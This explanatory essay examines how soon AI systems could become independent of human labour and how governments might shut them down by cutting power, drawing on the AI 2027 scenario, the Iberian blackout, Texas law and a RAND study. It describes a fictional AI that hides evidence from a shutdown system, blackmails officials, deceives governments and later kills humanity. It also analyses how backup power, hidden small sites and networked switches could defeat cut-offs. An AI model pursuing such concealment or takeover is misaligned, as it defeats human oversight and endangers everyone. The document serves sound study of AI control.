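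Researchers who work on existential risk object that RAND used the wrong threshold, because conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. In May 1940, German bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered almost at once. An AI system that had gained control in a similar way could have people build robots and chip plants for decades, and kill those people only when it no longer needed them, if it still wanted to.

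The comparison is loose, because the German army had already invaded, whereas an AI system would need an equally convincing threat, or enough money and willing helpers to do without one. But the objection does seem to limit what we can conclude from RAND's result. The difficulty of killing 800,000 scattered survivors matters much less if an AI system already has control than if it strikes before gaining it. People could also be needed without being in charge, as the Dutch were when Germany relied on their factories and workers throughout the occupation.

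## The AI 2027 scenario: relying on people before robots

In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), a philosopher warns that machines are evolving and may one day rule over people. The philosopher argues that machines can reproduce even though people have to build them, just as red clover can reproduce even though it needs bumblebees to pollinate it.

By this standard AI systems already reproduce quickly, because companies keep buying more chips and power for them. An AI system that wanted more hardware could therefore start by paying, persuading or coercing people to build it, and use robots later. AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes how this might happen. It has two endings. In the one the group found more plausible, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, races a Chinese rival and loses control of its AI systems.

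### Why Agent-5 waits

By December 2027 in the scenario, OpenBrain's best system, Agent-5, is far better than any person at AI research and advises senior officials. It wants power for itself and its predecessor, and could plausibly attempt a coup. But people could probably still "pull the plug", so it carries on being useful. OpenBrain and the government have agreed on an emergency shutdown system for data centres, and Agent-5 makes sure nobody sees evidence that would prompt a shutdown.

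Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, explain the reasoning in its notes. By waiting a few years, Agent-5 would lose only a tiny part of the resources it could eventually reach in space, while a failed coup could let people stop it for good, since they still have nuclear weapons and more physical power. Agent-5 also designs its own successors, so it needn't fear that its developer will replace it with something that has other goals. In the podcast episode *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (Filan, 2026), Lifland said that the AI systems are "not in a rush" and want to be extremely confident of surviving on their own.

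In the meantime, Agent-5 mostly does ordinary lobbying. It gives excellent advice, trades favours between politicians, and occasionally blackmails an official when it is sure of getting away with it. AI 2027 says the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as persuasive as a typical corporate lobbyist. Agent-5 also convinces the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, while China's own AI makes the same argument in Beijing about the United States. This gives both governments a reason to build robots as fast as they can.

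Agent-5's dependence on people deters it from killing them for two and a half years, but it uses that time to end the dependence, with their help. The scenario describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their future. They lose control about two years before Agent-5 stops depending on them, much as Cotra thinks could happen.

### The special economic zones

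In 2028 both countries set up special economic zones, where AI systems plan the factories and the government waives most regulations. Investors put in trillions of dollars. People who have lost their jobs to AI move there for very high pay, and Agent-5 directs every detail of their work through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses.

In a September 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo said he expected that AI systems would at first pay millions of people to work in the zones. Someone who knew nothing about construction could point a phone at the job, and an AI would tell them which part goes where. The AI systems would also buy car factories or partner with their owners, and convert the factories to make machine tools and robots for mining, construction and factory work. Those robots would help build the next factories.

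In the scenario, the zones make a million robots a month by the end of 2028. Humanoid makers shipped about 5,400 a month in the third quarter of 2026, so humanoid output would have to double roughly every four months to reach a million by then. It has lately doubled about every seven months. The scenario's total is easier to reach because it includes other kinds of robot, but it still amounts to 12 million a year. Denain and Rivière thought that making 5 to 10 million humanoids a year would be plausible two years after that date.

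"AI 2027" uses the Second World War as its main precedent, when American car factories switched to making planes and tanks. It assumes that a million superintelligences could manage a similar conversion about five times as fast, and describes this as a guess. American carmakers stopped making civilian cars in February 1942, and the country's arms production peaked in late 1943. A fifth of the time between those dates is about four months, which is less than the six months that Denain and Rivière give as the fastest time for converting one car plant.

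The scenario also says that the zones would double in size in about a year if they had to supply themselves. This is based partly on a rough calculation for Tesla's Shanghai factory, which makes about 1.5 million tons of cars a year. The factory itself would weigh about 600,000 tons if it weighed as much per square foot of floor area as the Empire State Building, so it produces its own weight in about five months. But the calculation leaves out the weight of the factories that made the steel, glass and electronics. Binder's estimate, which is also about a year, is better evidence for the doubling time because it counts suppliers.

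At first, the zones buy materials from human mines and take over existing equipment, which lets them double in size in less than a year. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect these outside supplies to matter less as the zones grow. By the time the robot economy is as large as the human one, it would need its own mines and energy, and its factories would already have built the machinery for them.

In the scenario, robots have filled the zones and large parts of the ocean by early 2030, only about a year and a half after mid-2028. If the robot economy doubled every six months, it would grow eightfold in that time, so it would have to start at an eighth of the size of the human economy to catch up. If it doubled every three months, it could start at less than 2%. A smaller robot economy might be able to survive without people, but the AI systems in the scenario aim to be sure of survival.

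By late 2029 people have realised that they are obsolete. A few still trade with the robot economy, for example by collecting old equipment for scrap, and managers pretend to manage. Everyone else lives very comfortably on a basic income. The AI systems wait several months and then, in mid-2030, kill almost everyone with biological weapons and use drones to find the survivors.

People see the factories go up throughout this period, but they take them as evidence of prosperity and military strength rather than as a warning. Every week without a betrayal makes people trust the AI systems more. This part of the scenario seems more believable than the production figures, because it needs no new technology. Governments and investors would have good reasons to want robot factories whether or not the AI systems running them could be trusted.

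### What the authors have revised

The authors have changed their dates several times. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by the co-author Scott Alexander, reports that Kokotajlo's median forecast for very rapid AI progress had slipped to 2028 by publication. In January 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported a longer delay, with AI systems coding autonomously in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the authors estimated that progress had been about two-thirds as fast as in the scenario.

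The forecasts then shifted back toward earlier dates. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that they all now expect AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They base this largely on an estimate by METR, from which they calculate that AI is already speeding up progress at Anthropic 1.7-fold, which is five months ahead of the scenario.

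These forecasts are about research and office work, so they give no reason to expect gearboxes to be built or mines to be opened any sooner. If AI research keeps to the scenario's schedule but the robots come late, very capable AI systems will depend on people for longer and have more reason to become good at managing them.

### Ten times the output from the same bodies

AI-directed human labour is physical work done by people who follow an AI system's instructions. Forethought expects it to come before fully automated factories because it needs only better AI and ordinary equipment such as phones. The AI system would monitor work through cameras and microphones, correct each worker's mistakes as they happen, look for ways to improve the whole factory, and coordinate thousands of people on one project.

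Forethought estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold, by multiplying three gains:

| Source of the gain | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run organisations | 3 | Top firms are about three times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | 2 | People who lose office jobs take up physical work |

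The product is 12, which Forethought reports as about 10. The second factor looks the weakest. Top firms often have better machines and staff as well as better managers, and an AI system can't give every firm the best machines through instructions alone. The first factor already includes some of the advantage of better staff. If management alone accounted for a factor of 1.5, the total would be 6. The third factor has a similar problem, since twice as many workers need more tools and materials, although a factory could put some of the workers on a night shift.

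Even a sixfold gain would be very large, but it would be a one-off because there is a limit to how fast people can work. Forethought expects demand for more labour to drive the switch to robots after that.

The effect of AI guidance on the skill workers need may matter more than its effect on output. If an AI system can talk a novice through a repair, people who already know how to do it become easier to replace. This would work better for wiring a building than for polishing an EUV mirror, which takes manual skill that descriptions do little to teach.

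### AI agents as employers

Software has directed physical work for years. Warehouse workers collect goods by following a computer's voice in a headset, and apps assign jobs to millions of drivers and couriers. In these cases a company decides what the software is for. In 2026, however, AI agents began to choose tasks and look for people to do them.

RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents advertise errands and pay people to run them. Tens of thousands of people signed up within days, but the site listed far fewer jobs. A WIRED reporter who tried the site earned nothing, and much of the work he found was publicity for AI start-ups. The same year, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in real businesses, had an agent called Luna run a shop in San Francisco. Luna advertised for staff, interviewed applicants and chose whom to hire, though Andon Labs is the legal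 employer.

These experiments were tiny, and neither produced any energy or AI hardware. They do suggest that an AI system could fairly easily find people willing to work for it. Organizing their work to produce something like a functioning transformer factory would be harder.

### How many people AI systems need

Cotra's figure of tens of millions of people is a guess, and in the *Asterisk* interview she calls for someone to work it out properly. She suggests asking how many people could die today without affecting the AI systems. She thinks the number needed could eventually fall to thousands, with millions of robots doing most of the work and people handling the remaining tasks.

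Cotra and Lee disagree about those edges. Lee lists logging, mining, climbing telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cables, and crawling under buildings to connect them. He thinks the total would be well above thousands, perhaps in the tens or hundreds of millions, because such jobs are so scattered.

The number of people AI systems would need depends on how many sites must be staffed. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes roughly five employees, since a week has 168 hours and people need holidays. NVIDIA's latest racks use parts from more than 350 factory sites, so keeping just one person on duty at each would take about 1,750 employees. At that rate, ten thousand mines, power stations and factories would need 50,000, and a million would need five million.

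Jobs that can wait need far fewer people. Suppose there were a million repairs a year on poles and in crawl spaces, each taking two days including travel. Someone who works 220 days a year could do 110, so about 9,000 travelling workers could do them all. Lee's objection is therefore strongest for places where things often go wrong and the repair can't wait for a travelling worker. AI systems could reduce the number of such places by keeping spare machines, or by making fewer kinds of product than a modern economy does.

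However, these totals leave out everyone who supports the workers. A miner needs food, clothes and medicine, and so do the people who supply those goods. Cotra's version of the question would include all of these people.

AI direction could also reduce the number of workers needed. If Forethought's first two factors are right, each worker would produce six times as much, so work that now takes 30 million people would take five million. That is still far more than thousands, so robots would have to account for most of the reduction.

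The number of people an AI system needs affects whether it could pay them or force them to work. At $100,000 each, 10,000 workers would cost $1 billion a year, which a large AI company could easily afford. Thirty million would cost $3 trillion, about a tenth of American GDP, and an AI system would practically have to run a large country to employ them. Force would also be harder to use, since a few guards can hold a thousand captives in one place but not millions scattered around the world.

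The number of people an AI system needs also determines whom that dependence protects. A system that needs 10,000 people has a reason to keep them alive, but no such reason to spare the other eight billion.

### Needed but not in charge

If AI systems needed tens of millions of workers, those workers might have a lot of power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that being useful gives people influence, but that they could lose this influence without any AI system plotting against them.

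The argument starts from how society works now. About 60% of American GDP goes to workers, who spend their wages on things they want, so companies make those things. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and educated workers, which gives even dictators some reason to provide schools and avoid revolts. As AI systems take over the work, companies and governments have less need to please people. A company that insists on close human oversight loses business to one that doesn't, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens.

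Kulveit and colleagues point out that societies that depended entirely on human labour have still seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide. Dependence gave people some influence and eventually brought down the worst systems, but it didn't put workers in charge or protect everyone in the meantime.

People could also lose their bargaining power before AI systems stop needing them. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise early in automation and then collapse before the last tasks are automated. In the Jones and Tonetti scenario, by contrast, the people who do the last tasks end up with nearly all the income. The outcome probably depends on how many other people can do the same job. If an AI system can coach anybody through it, a worker who asks for more money is competing with everyone who has already lost a job.

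Workers may have power because they can strike, refuse particular tasks, or demand a say in how the AI systems are run. Lee accepts that people with cameras and earpieces could keep an AI-run society going a decade or more before robots could, but he hopes they wouldn't put up with it. A general refusal would be hard to overcome while AI systems needed tens of millions of people, because nobody has that many guards or replacements.

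People would first have to know there was something to refuse. The workers in AI 2027's zones are very well paid and think they are helping their country. Their instructions, and perhaps much of their news, come from the AI system they would be striking against. The system could also divide the work so that few of them knew what they were building.

Even workers who understand the situation can lose. In September 1944, about 30,000 Dutch railway workers went on strike to help the Allied armies. The German occupiers brought in their own railwaymen to run the military trains and blocked food shipments for weeks, which worsened a famine that killed around 20,000 people. The Germans needed some train service, but not all of it, and they didn't need those particular workers to run it.

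The effect of a walkout would depend largely on which workers took part. AI systems with a large stock of chips could wait years for chipmakers to return, but if the people who run the power grid walked out, the AI systems might have only hours or days to replace them.

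## Cutting the power: the 2025 Iberian blackout and a Texas law

If grid workers could stop AI systems by walking out, governments might be able to do the same by ordering the power off. Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, mentioned cutting the power in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk the BBC broadcast on 15 May 1951. While explaining why people dislike the thought of an intelligent machine, he asked where people would be if machines came to think more intelligently than humans. He suggested in passing that people might control the machines "by turning off the power at strategic moments", but said they would feel humbled even if this worked.

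No government has ever cut off a country's electricity to stop an AI system, but the accidental Iberian blackout of 2025 gives some idea of how doing so would affect computers and people.

### The day Spain and Portugal lost power

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the grid failed across mainland Spain and Portugal. *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), by the European grid operators' association ENTSO-E, attributes the failure to many interacting faults, mostly in how Spain controlled voltage. Voltage rose, generators disconnected to protect themselves, and each disconnection made the problem worse. According to the trade site Digital Substation, the collapse took about 90 seconds and cut off all 31.5 gigawatts that the two countries were using. Dawn's *Power returns to most of Spain, Portugal after massive blackout* (2025) reported that the blackout affected nearly all of the peninsula, where almost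 60 million people live.

Estimates of how long the blackout lasted vary, probably because power came back at different times in different places. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* gives about ten hours. *SPARC* (Shreedhar, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2026), a study of how the internet depends on the grid, gives 12 hours for Portugal and 16 for Spain.

The order in which things failed matters more here. Beck Peccoz (2025), in *Portugal and Spain blackout and its recovery*, described it from the point of view of ESpanix, a Spanish internet exchange, which is a place where networks pass traffic to each other:

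| When it failed | What failed |
|---|---|
| At once | Trains, trams, metros, lifts, traffic lights, electronic payments, most local internet connections |
| After about two hours | Mobile data |
| After about four hours | Mobile calls |
| Gradually | Small data centres, regional radio and television |
| Not at all | Airports, hospitals, water supply, national broadcasters, the core of the internet, and the main data centres with one exception |

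Rescuers had to get some 35,000 people off more than 100 stranded trains, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). GSMA's *From Vulnerability to Resilience* found that more than a third of mobile users in Portugal had no service at the worst point on the evening of the blackout.

The authorities confirmed that the blackout also killed seven people in Spain and one in Portugal, but the true number may be much higher. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez et al., 2025) estimated that Spain had 147 more deaths than expected over three days. The uncertainty range is −35 to 330, so the whole excess could be due to chance. The evidence is stronger for people aged 65 to 84, among whom there were 94 more deaths than expected, with a range of 63 to 125.

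### The computers outlasted their users

Spain had 156 data centres and Portugal had 41 at the time of the blackout, according to BeBeez's *Spain and Portugal hit by massive power outage* (2025). They switched to batteries and then to diesel generators, and most of the big ones kept running. Equinix, a large data-centre company, told reporters that all its sites in both countries stayed fully operational.

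Internet traffic still fell during the blackout. Hohlfeld found in *When the Lights Went Out* that traffic at four of the peninsula's largest internet exchanges dropped by 33% to 70% within minutes, then settled at about the level of a normal night. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, saw traffic in Portugal halve at once, and within five hours it was down about 90%. But Aben and de Kock (2025) found in *How RIS Saw the Iberian Power Outage* no significant change in the links they monitor between networks. So most of the drop seems to have come from people losing their connections while the central equipment kept running.

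The exception was a major data centre whose diesel generators began to fail hours into the blackout. Part of the building lost power, and Hohlfeld found that this failure disrupted global internet routing more than the loss of two national grids had.

Other sites were at risk of running out of fuel. A common industry standard requires data centres to store enough for 12 hours at full load. Shreedhar and colleagues point out that a Spanish site with only that much would have lost power four hours before the grid returned, unless someone delivered more. Deliveries were difficult because petrol stations couldn't pump and tankers got stuck in traffic. Beck Peccoz describes a small data centre in Madrid where staff siphoned fuel from their own cars and had 20 minutes' worth left when the grid came back.

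AI systems that expected a long power cut could stretch their fuel by computing less. If a site cut its demand to a tenth, 12 hours of diesel would last somewhat less than five days, because generators waste fuel at low loads. A government that wanted the site off could stop tankers from reaching it, but would have to keep other tankers moving because hospitals and waterworks would need diesel too.

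A general power cut therefore looks like a poor way to shut down an AI system. It stops trains and lifts immediately, but big data centres may keep running for half a day or much longer. The Iberian sites were mostly ordinary data centres, and a cluster that only trains AI models might have less backup power, because training can resume later from a saved copy. Even then, the people who had to deal with the AI system would lose phone service within hours.

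The blackout is more reassuring as evidence of how much AI systems still need people. Engineers had to restart the Spanish grid with power from France and Morocco, and a panel of 49 experts took ten months to explain the failure. If nobody had been alive, AI systems would have had to restart the grid themselves before the diesel ran out.

### Disconnecting only the data centre

Cutting power to a single site avoids most of the harm, but it requires knowing which substation feeds that site. Shreedhar and colleagues explain that normally only a building's owner and the grid operator know this, so they guessed from public maps, listing the three nearest high-voltage substations for each of 552 European buildings that house internet exchanges. In the Netherlands, where network operators publish the connections, the list included the right substation for 58 of 61 buildings.

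Their simulations also suggest that switching off whole substations is risky. Losing the 5% of substations that matter most to the grid would directly cut power to only 0.1% of the exchange sites. But if the loss then split the grid into disconnected parts, as has happened in several real blackouts, 9% to 52% of the sites would lose power. Disconnecting a data centre at its own grid connection would be safer. Utilities can usually do this for the largest sites, which connect straight to high-voltage lines.

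Texas now requires new sites to be ready for it. The state has attracted many data centres, and its grid has little capacity to import power from its neighbours. During a winter storm in February 2021, the grid operator, ERCOT, had to cut off millions of homes to prevent a complete collapse. Engineers call this firm load shed, meaning cuts to customers who normally have a right to uninterrupted power. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (2025), which the governor signed in June of that year, moves some of the burden onto large users. It contains three separate powers:

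| | Compulsory cut | Order to use backup | Paid programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Customers on high-voltage transmission lines that connected after 2025, except critical industrial and gas sites | New or expanded sites above 75 megawatts with backup for at least half their demand | Sites of 75 megawatts or more that volunteer |
| When it applies | During firm load shed | In a shortage, after ERCOT has used nearly all the reserves it can buy | Before an expected emergency, with at least 24 hours' notice |
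| What happens | The utility reduces or cuts the site's supply | The site must start its generators or use less power | The site uses less until the emergency is over |

In each case ERCOT decides whether the grid is short of power, and in the first two the local utility deals with the customer. The utility must develop a procedure for the compulsory cut, which includes installing any necessary equipment before the site connects. The law does not specify which equipment. Utilities must also consult the customer where feasible, so that a data centre can shut down in an orderly way.

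The compulsory cut applies to customers of any size. The law firm Butler Snow, in *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation*, interprets it as covering every non-critical customer that connects at transmission voltage after 31 December 2025. Older data centres are exempt from the cut, so its coverage has grown since January 2026 only as new sites have come online. The Public Utility Commission of Texas decides many of the details and may also lower the 75-megawatt threshold for new connections. In June 2025, the commission opened a project to implement the law, according to the law firm McGuireWoods.

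The law's stated aims are grid reliability, business development and avoiding wasted spending on infrastructure. It doesn't let ERCOT use these powers on the grounds that an AI system is behaving dangerously. The powers also limit only the electricity a site takes from the grid, so its computers can keep running on other sources. A data centre can comply with the second power by starting its generators, and nothing in the first stops a disconnected site from running its own. The compulsory cut doesn't apply to sites that never connect to the grid and make all their own electricity from gas.

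Texas shows that a government can make cut-off equipment a condition of connecting to the grid. Companies accepted this because they wanted the electricity. A legislature could adapt the law by adding AI safety as a reason to order a cut-off and requiring the site to shut down its batteries and generators too.

California's legislature tried a different approach in 2024 with SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to be able to shut them down promptly. The requirement did not involve the grid, and the governor vetoed the bill. The essay *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* goes further and treats kill switches as a form of "democratic leverage" over an AI system that has escaped its developers.

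### RAND's options of last resort

A switch at one data centre would be of limited use against an AI system that had already copied itself to computers around the world. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considered three options for the United States to counter such a system alone and at short notice. He assumed that the system threatened people on a huge scale and could keep going without human maintainers. That makes his problem harder than today's, since an AI system that needed human maintainers would be easier to wear down.

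The first is to explode nuclear weapons in space. Each explosion would produce an electromagnetic pulse, which creates sudden high voltages in wires and can destroy electronics. Only an area of about 100,000 square kilometres under each explosion would get close to the full effect, so covering a tenth of the Earth's land would take about 150 explosions:

0.1 × 150 million km² / 100,000 km² = 150

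Even then, a metal-clad building without windows would weaken the pulse tenfold, and big data centres often have good shielding. Power lines are much more exposed. The result would probably be a bit like the Iberian blackout but far worse, with people losing their grid while many of the computers survived. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war. Vermeer considers the option very unattractive and writes that if the authorities knew where the AI system was running, they would probably do better to cut power to those data centres or that region.

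Shutting down the internet would leave the computers running but make it harder for them to coordinate. Vermeer looked at interfering with the systems that direct traffic and look up addresses, and at physically disconnecting internet exchanges. Interfering with either system would need the cooperation of many organisations, and a capable AI system might find ways around it. There are more than 1,000 exchanges, plus over 600 undersea cables in use or planned, and private links would survive even if all of these went down. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some groups of cables could still disrupt most traffic. But this would also hinder banks, industrial control systems, emergency services and the people trying to remove the AI system.

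Vermeer's third option is to fight the AI system with other software. One kind, which he calls "digital vermin", would copy itself from computer to computer and use up the machines' processing time. Another would find and delete the AI system. He thinks this option is somewhat more likely to work, and it would do less damage to everyone else. But neither kind of software exists yet, and the second might need so much independence to beat a capable AI system that people could lose control of it too.

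Vermeer concludes that none of these tools is likely to be reliable, which makes prevention very important, and that governments should plan together before a crisis. His pessimism doesn't extend to cutting power to individual data centres, which he left out because he was looking for options with global reach. He expects such local measures to be an essential part of any overall response.

### What a working switch would take

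To stop an AI system by cutting its power, government officials would have to detect the problem, find the hardware, have the authority to disconnect it, act in time and accept the consequences. If each step had an independent 90% chance of success, all five would succeed 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The steps aren't independent, because an AI system that is good at hiding its aims would probably also be good at hiding where it runs.

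Detection may be the hardest part. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior advisers to the American president during a global cyberattack by AI agents. One of their main needs was to work out who was behind the attack. If officials suspect a foreign government, they will think about retaliation, not about turning off their own country's data centres. In "AI 2027", the shutdown system works, but Agent-5 never gives anyone a reason to use it.

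The biggest sites are easy to find because a utility knows which customers draw 100 megawatts. Smaller sites are harder to pick out. One megawatt, roughly what a large office building uses, can run about 670 H100s with their supporting equipment. By Binder's estimate of the brain's computing power, those H100s could do the work of about 1,300 people. If AI systems need a hundred times as much computing as the brain, the same site could do the work of only 13 people, and hiding a large AI population in office buildings would be much less practical.

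The owner of a data centre already has the authority to turn it off and can do so faster than anyone else. But the owner also loses the most money from a shutdown, and may be the last to accept that its product is dangerous. A government can overrule the owner if the law allows it, but only within its borders. The United States can't order a Chinese data centre to shut down, and each country might hesitate to turn off its own AI systems while the other's kept running.

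How quickly a site can be shut down depends on who is in the building. After a utility opens the switch, backup power could keep the site running for 12 hours or more. Someone inside can stop everything much faster, and many computer rooms have an emergency button that also cuts off the batteries. This is one way human staff currently protect people. If robots ran the site, the police might have to break in, or surround it and wait for the fuel to run out. The cut-off equipment also needs to work by hand, since an AI system might be able to interfere with a switch that utilities operate over a network.

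The cost matters because officials will rarely be certain. Suppose they put the chance that the danger is real at p. If a shutdown would cost C and would prevent a loss of L, it is worth ordering when:

p > C / L

If a week without AI would cost $50 billion and a shutdown could prevent $1 trillion of damage, officials should order one when they think the danger is more than 5% likely. If the economy relied on AI ten times as much, a week's shutdown would cost $500 billion and the threshold would rise to 50%. If the danger were extinction, the loss would be so large that even a small probability would justify a shutdown, but officials who had already ordered several on false alarms might find it hard to order another.

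People who think AI would be easy to switch off point out that the most capable systems run in a few huge buildings. They currently seem right about the engineering, especially for training. Meta's Llama 3 training run recovered from hundreds of unexpected stops, so a deliberate pause of a few days would cost the company money but hardly affect anyone else.

The more that hospitals, banks and grid operators rely on AI, the more switching off the systems that customers use would affect people outside the data centre as the Iberian blackout did. Spanish hospitals got through that day because they had their own generators. The equivalent for AI would be ensuring that essential services can run without it for a few weeks, and practising doing so. This would cost money in normal times, and companies that have replaced staff with AI systems would have to keep some people who know how to do the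 work.

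## Two forecasts: Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee

How long people have to prepare depends on when AI systems could do without them. In their 2026 conversation in *Asterisk*, Cotra and Lee gave dates for this that were about 40 years apart.

Cotra wrote on Planned Obsolescence in January that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten. Lee puts the chance of such a population below 10% even within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

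They disagree less about intelligence than these numbers suggest. Cotra mentioned a tweet in which Lee said he wouldn't be surprised if AI systems had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years. He expects building robot bodies to be the harder part. Once someone has a prototype with all the physical characteristics of a person, he thinks it will take another 10 to 20 years to make 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots. If his median is 50 years, he presumably expects the prototype to be 30 to 40 years away. Cotra's forecast leaves about ten years for everything, so she must expect both steps to go much faster or AI systems to need far fewer robots.

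### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In *Six milestones for AI automation*, Cotra (2026) divides the automation of an industry into stages by asking what would happen if all the people left. An industry reaches adequacy when its machines could produce at least something on their own. It reaches parity when losing the AI systems would hurt output more than losing the people. It reaches supremacy when output would rise if the people left. Chess has already reached supremacy, because a human partner only slows a computer down.

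These made-up numbers show the difference:

| Stage | Output without people | Output without AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 0% | 90% |
| Adequacy | 5% | 60% |
| Parity | 40% | 35% |
| Supremacy | 105% | 5% |

Cotra applies the stages to AI research and AI production, which gives six milestones. In April she thought AI research would reach adequacy within a couple of years, if it hadn't already. She expected parity perhaps two years after that, and supremacy within another year. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, by Ryan Greenblatt, gives two medians from her table, early 2030 for research parity and mid-2032 for production parity. Greenblatt's own medians are early 2031 and late 2034, though his production milestone also includes the ability to win wars.

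An industry can't reach parity before adequacy, so Cotra's median for production adequacy is mid-2032 at the latest. Even a little output would support some AI population. If 9% of accelerators failed each year, fabs making only 60,000 a year, about 1% of NVIDIA's recent Blackwell shipments, could keep about 670,000 running. The robots and power stations would also have to last. Cotra's definition of self-sufficiency also requires that the population be able to keep growing, which may be why she forecast a later date for it.

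### From research to production

Cotra expects production to follow research quickly because of what automated research would discover. On Planned Obsolescence, she writes that at research parity there would effectively be millions of researchers working on AI instead of thousands. The systems they developed could probably learn new skills, including controlling robots and making chips, from orders of magnitude less data than today's systems need.

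If she is right, robotics would no longer be short of data. The industry may need 100 million hours of it. A system that could learn from a thousandth as much would need 100,000 hours, a fifth of what the industry already has.

Cotra's medians for research parity and production parity are about 2.5 years apart, but she may expect a shorter wait between them. Greenblatt explains that the gap between two medians usually overstates the typical wait, because each step has a small chance of taking a very long time and these chances add up. His own medians for research parity and for AI that beats top experts at all remote work are about 3.5 years apart, but he expects a typical wait of about 1.75 years.

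A new fab usually takes two to four years to build, so Cotra's timetable seems plausible only if AI systems mostly take over existing fabs and power stations and have enough robots to staff them.

### Sidewalk robots and Waymo

Lee bases his doubts on machines that worked well long before they became common. About six years ago he went to George Mason University in Virginia to see Starship's delivery robots, boxes on wheels that bring people lunch at four miles an hour. He wrote at the time that they seemed about to be everywhere. Starship is now far bigger, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee doesn't know exactly why, but he suspects that making them reliable and easy to repair took a lot of engineering, that people still have to maintain them, and that the profits are small.

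Clara Collier, their interviewer, replied that automating a chip fab would be much more profitable. The sidewalk robots are therefore a poor guide to the parts of the AI production stack that AI companies most want to expand, though they may be a better guide to cheap, scattered jobs such as replacing cables on telephone poles.

Lee's other example is Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving taxi company. He said that ten years ago its software handled 99% of cases correctly, and that it proved very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99%. That improvement requires cutting errors a hundredfold, or halving them between six and seven times. It would take less than seven years if errors halved every year, but more than 13 if they halved every two years.

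Waymo's service grew quickly once the software worked. Liberal.gr's *Waymo* reports that the company provided 500,000 paid rides a week by March 2026, up from 50,000 in May 2024. At that pace, rides double about every six and a half months. In September it opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its total to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Within a single week the next month, it announced nearly 250 square miles of new coverage in five areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

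Waymo is still tiny next to Uber, whose customers take more than a million rides an hour, or at least 168 million a week. To match that, Waymo's ridership would have to grow about 340-fold from its level in March. This would take about four and a half years at Waymo's 2024 to 2026 pace, or more than eight if rides doubled every year.

Waymo's growth already looks less smooth. In *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) found that the company provided a record 1,528,823 rides in California in September, but only after a sluggish summer. Its cars drove nearly half of their miles without a passenger. People also still handle some of the failures. For example, police or firefighters in San Francisco occasionally have to deal with a stuck car.

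Waymo's record supports Lee's view that expansion takes years even after the technology works. It doesn't suggest that expansion takes decades, so his 50-year median depends mostly on how long it takes to build a good enough robot and automate the last few tasks.

Self-driving cars may also be an unusually slow case, because their mistakes can kill strangers. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, an earlier debate with Cotra in Asterisk, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued that AI systems will often have to learn to handle rare cases by doing real tasks inside organisations, and that this limits how fast they can improve. A robot in a fenced-off factory can practise with less danger to the public than a self-driving taxi, though a mistake in a working fab could still ruin many wafers.

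### What divides them

Cotra asked Lee to imagine that robots had bodies as good as people's and that their production doubled every year. She asked whether he would then extrapolate to the number of robots that AI systems need. Lee agreed that output and costs would be fairly predictable from that point, but said repairs would be a separate problem.

Going from the 54,000 or so humanoids shipped since the start of 2025 to 100 million would take about eleven doublings. If the total doubled every seven months, as production recently has, that would take between six and seven years. Lee's estimate of 10 to 20 years for this step implies a doubling every 11 to 22 months, which is cautious but not extreme. He doesn't think that period has started yet, because today's robots aren't good enough.

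They also disagree about whether the last few per cent of tasks will resist automation. AI systems without people would have to do every essential task, so it matters a lot whether the tasks become possible together or one by one. Suppose there are 10,000 essential tasks, and each has a 99.9% chance of being within reach of machines by some date. If the chances are independent, the chance that machines can do all of them is:

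0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.005%

If one general-purpose system learns them all in much the same way, the chance could be close to 99.9%. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over many jobs at around the same time, which is closer to the second case, while Lee's examples, from crawl spaces to a mine in Chile, are closer to the first. The truth is probably in between, since jobs that need the same sense of touch may all become possible at once, but robots have to learn the quirks of an old machine separately.

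Profit matters most for these last tasks. Lee expects companies to leave them to people for as long as people are cheaper. Cotra's timetable therefore probably requires general-purpose robots cheap enough that companies no longer have to justify automating each job separately.

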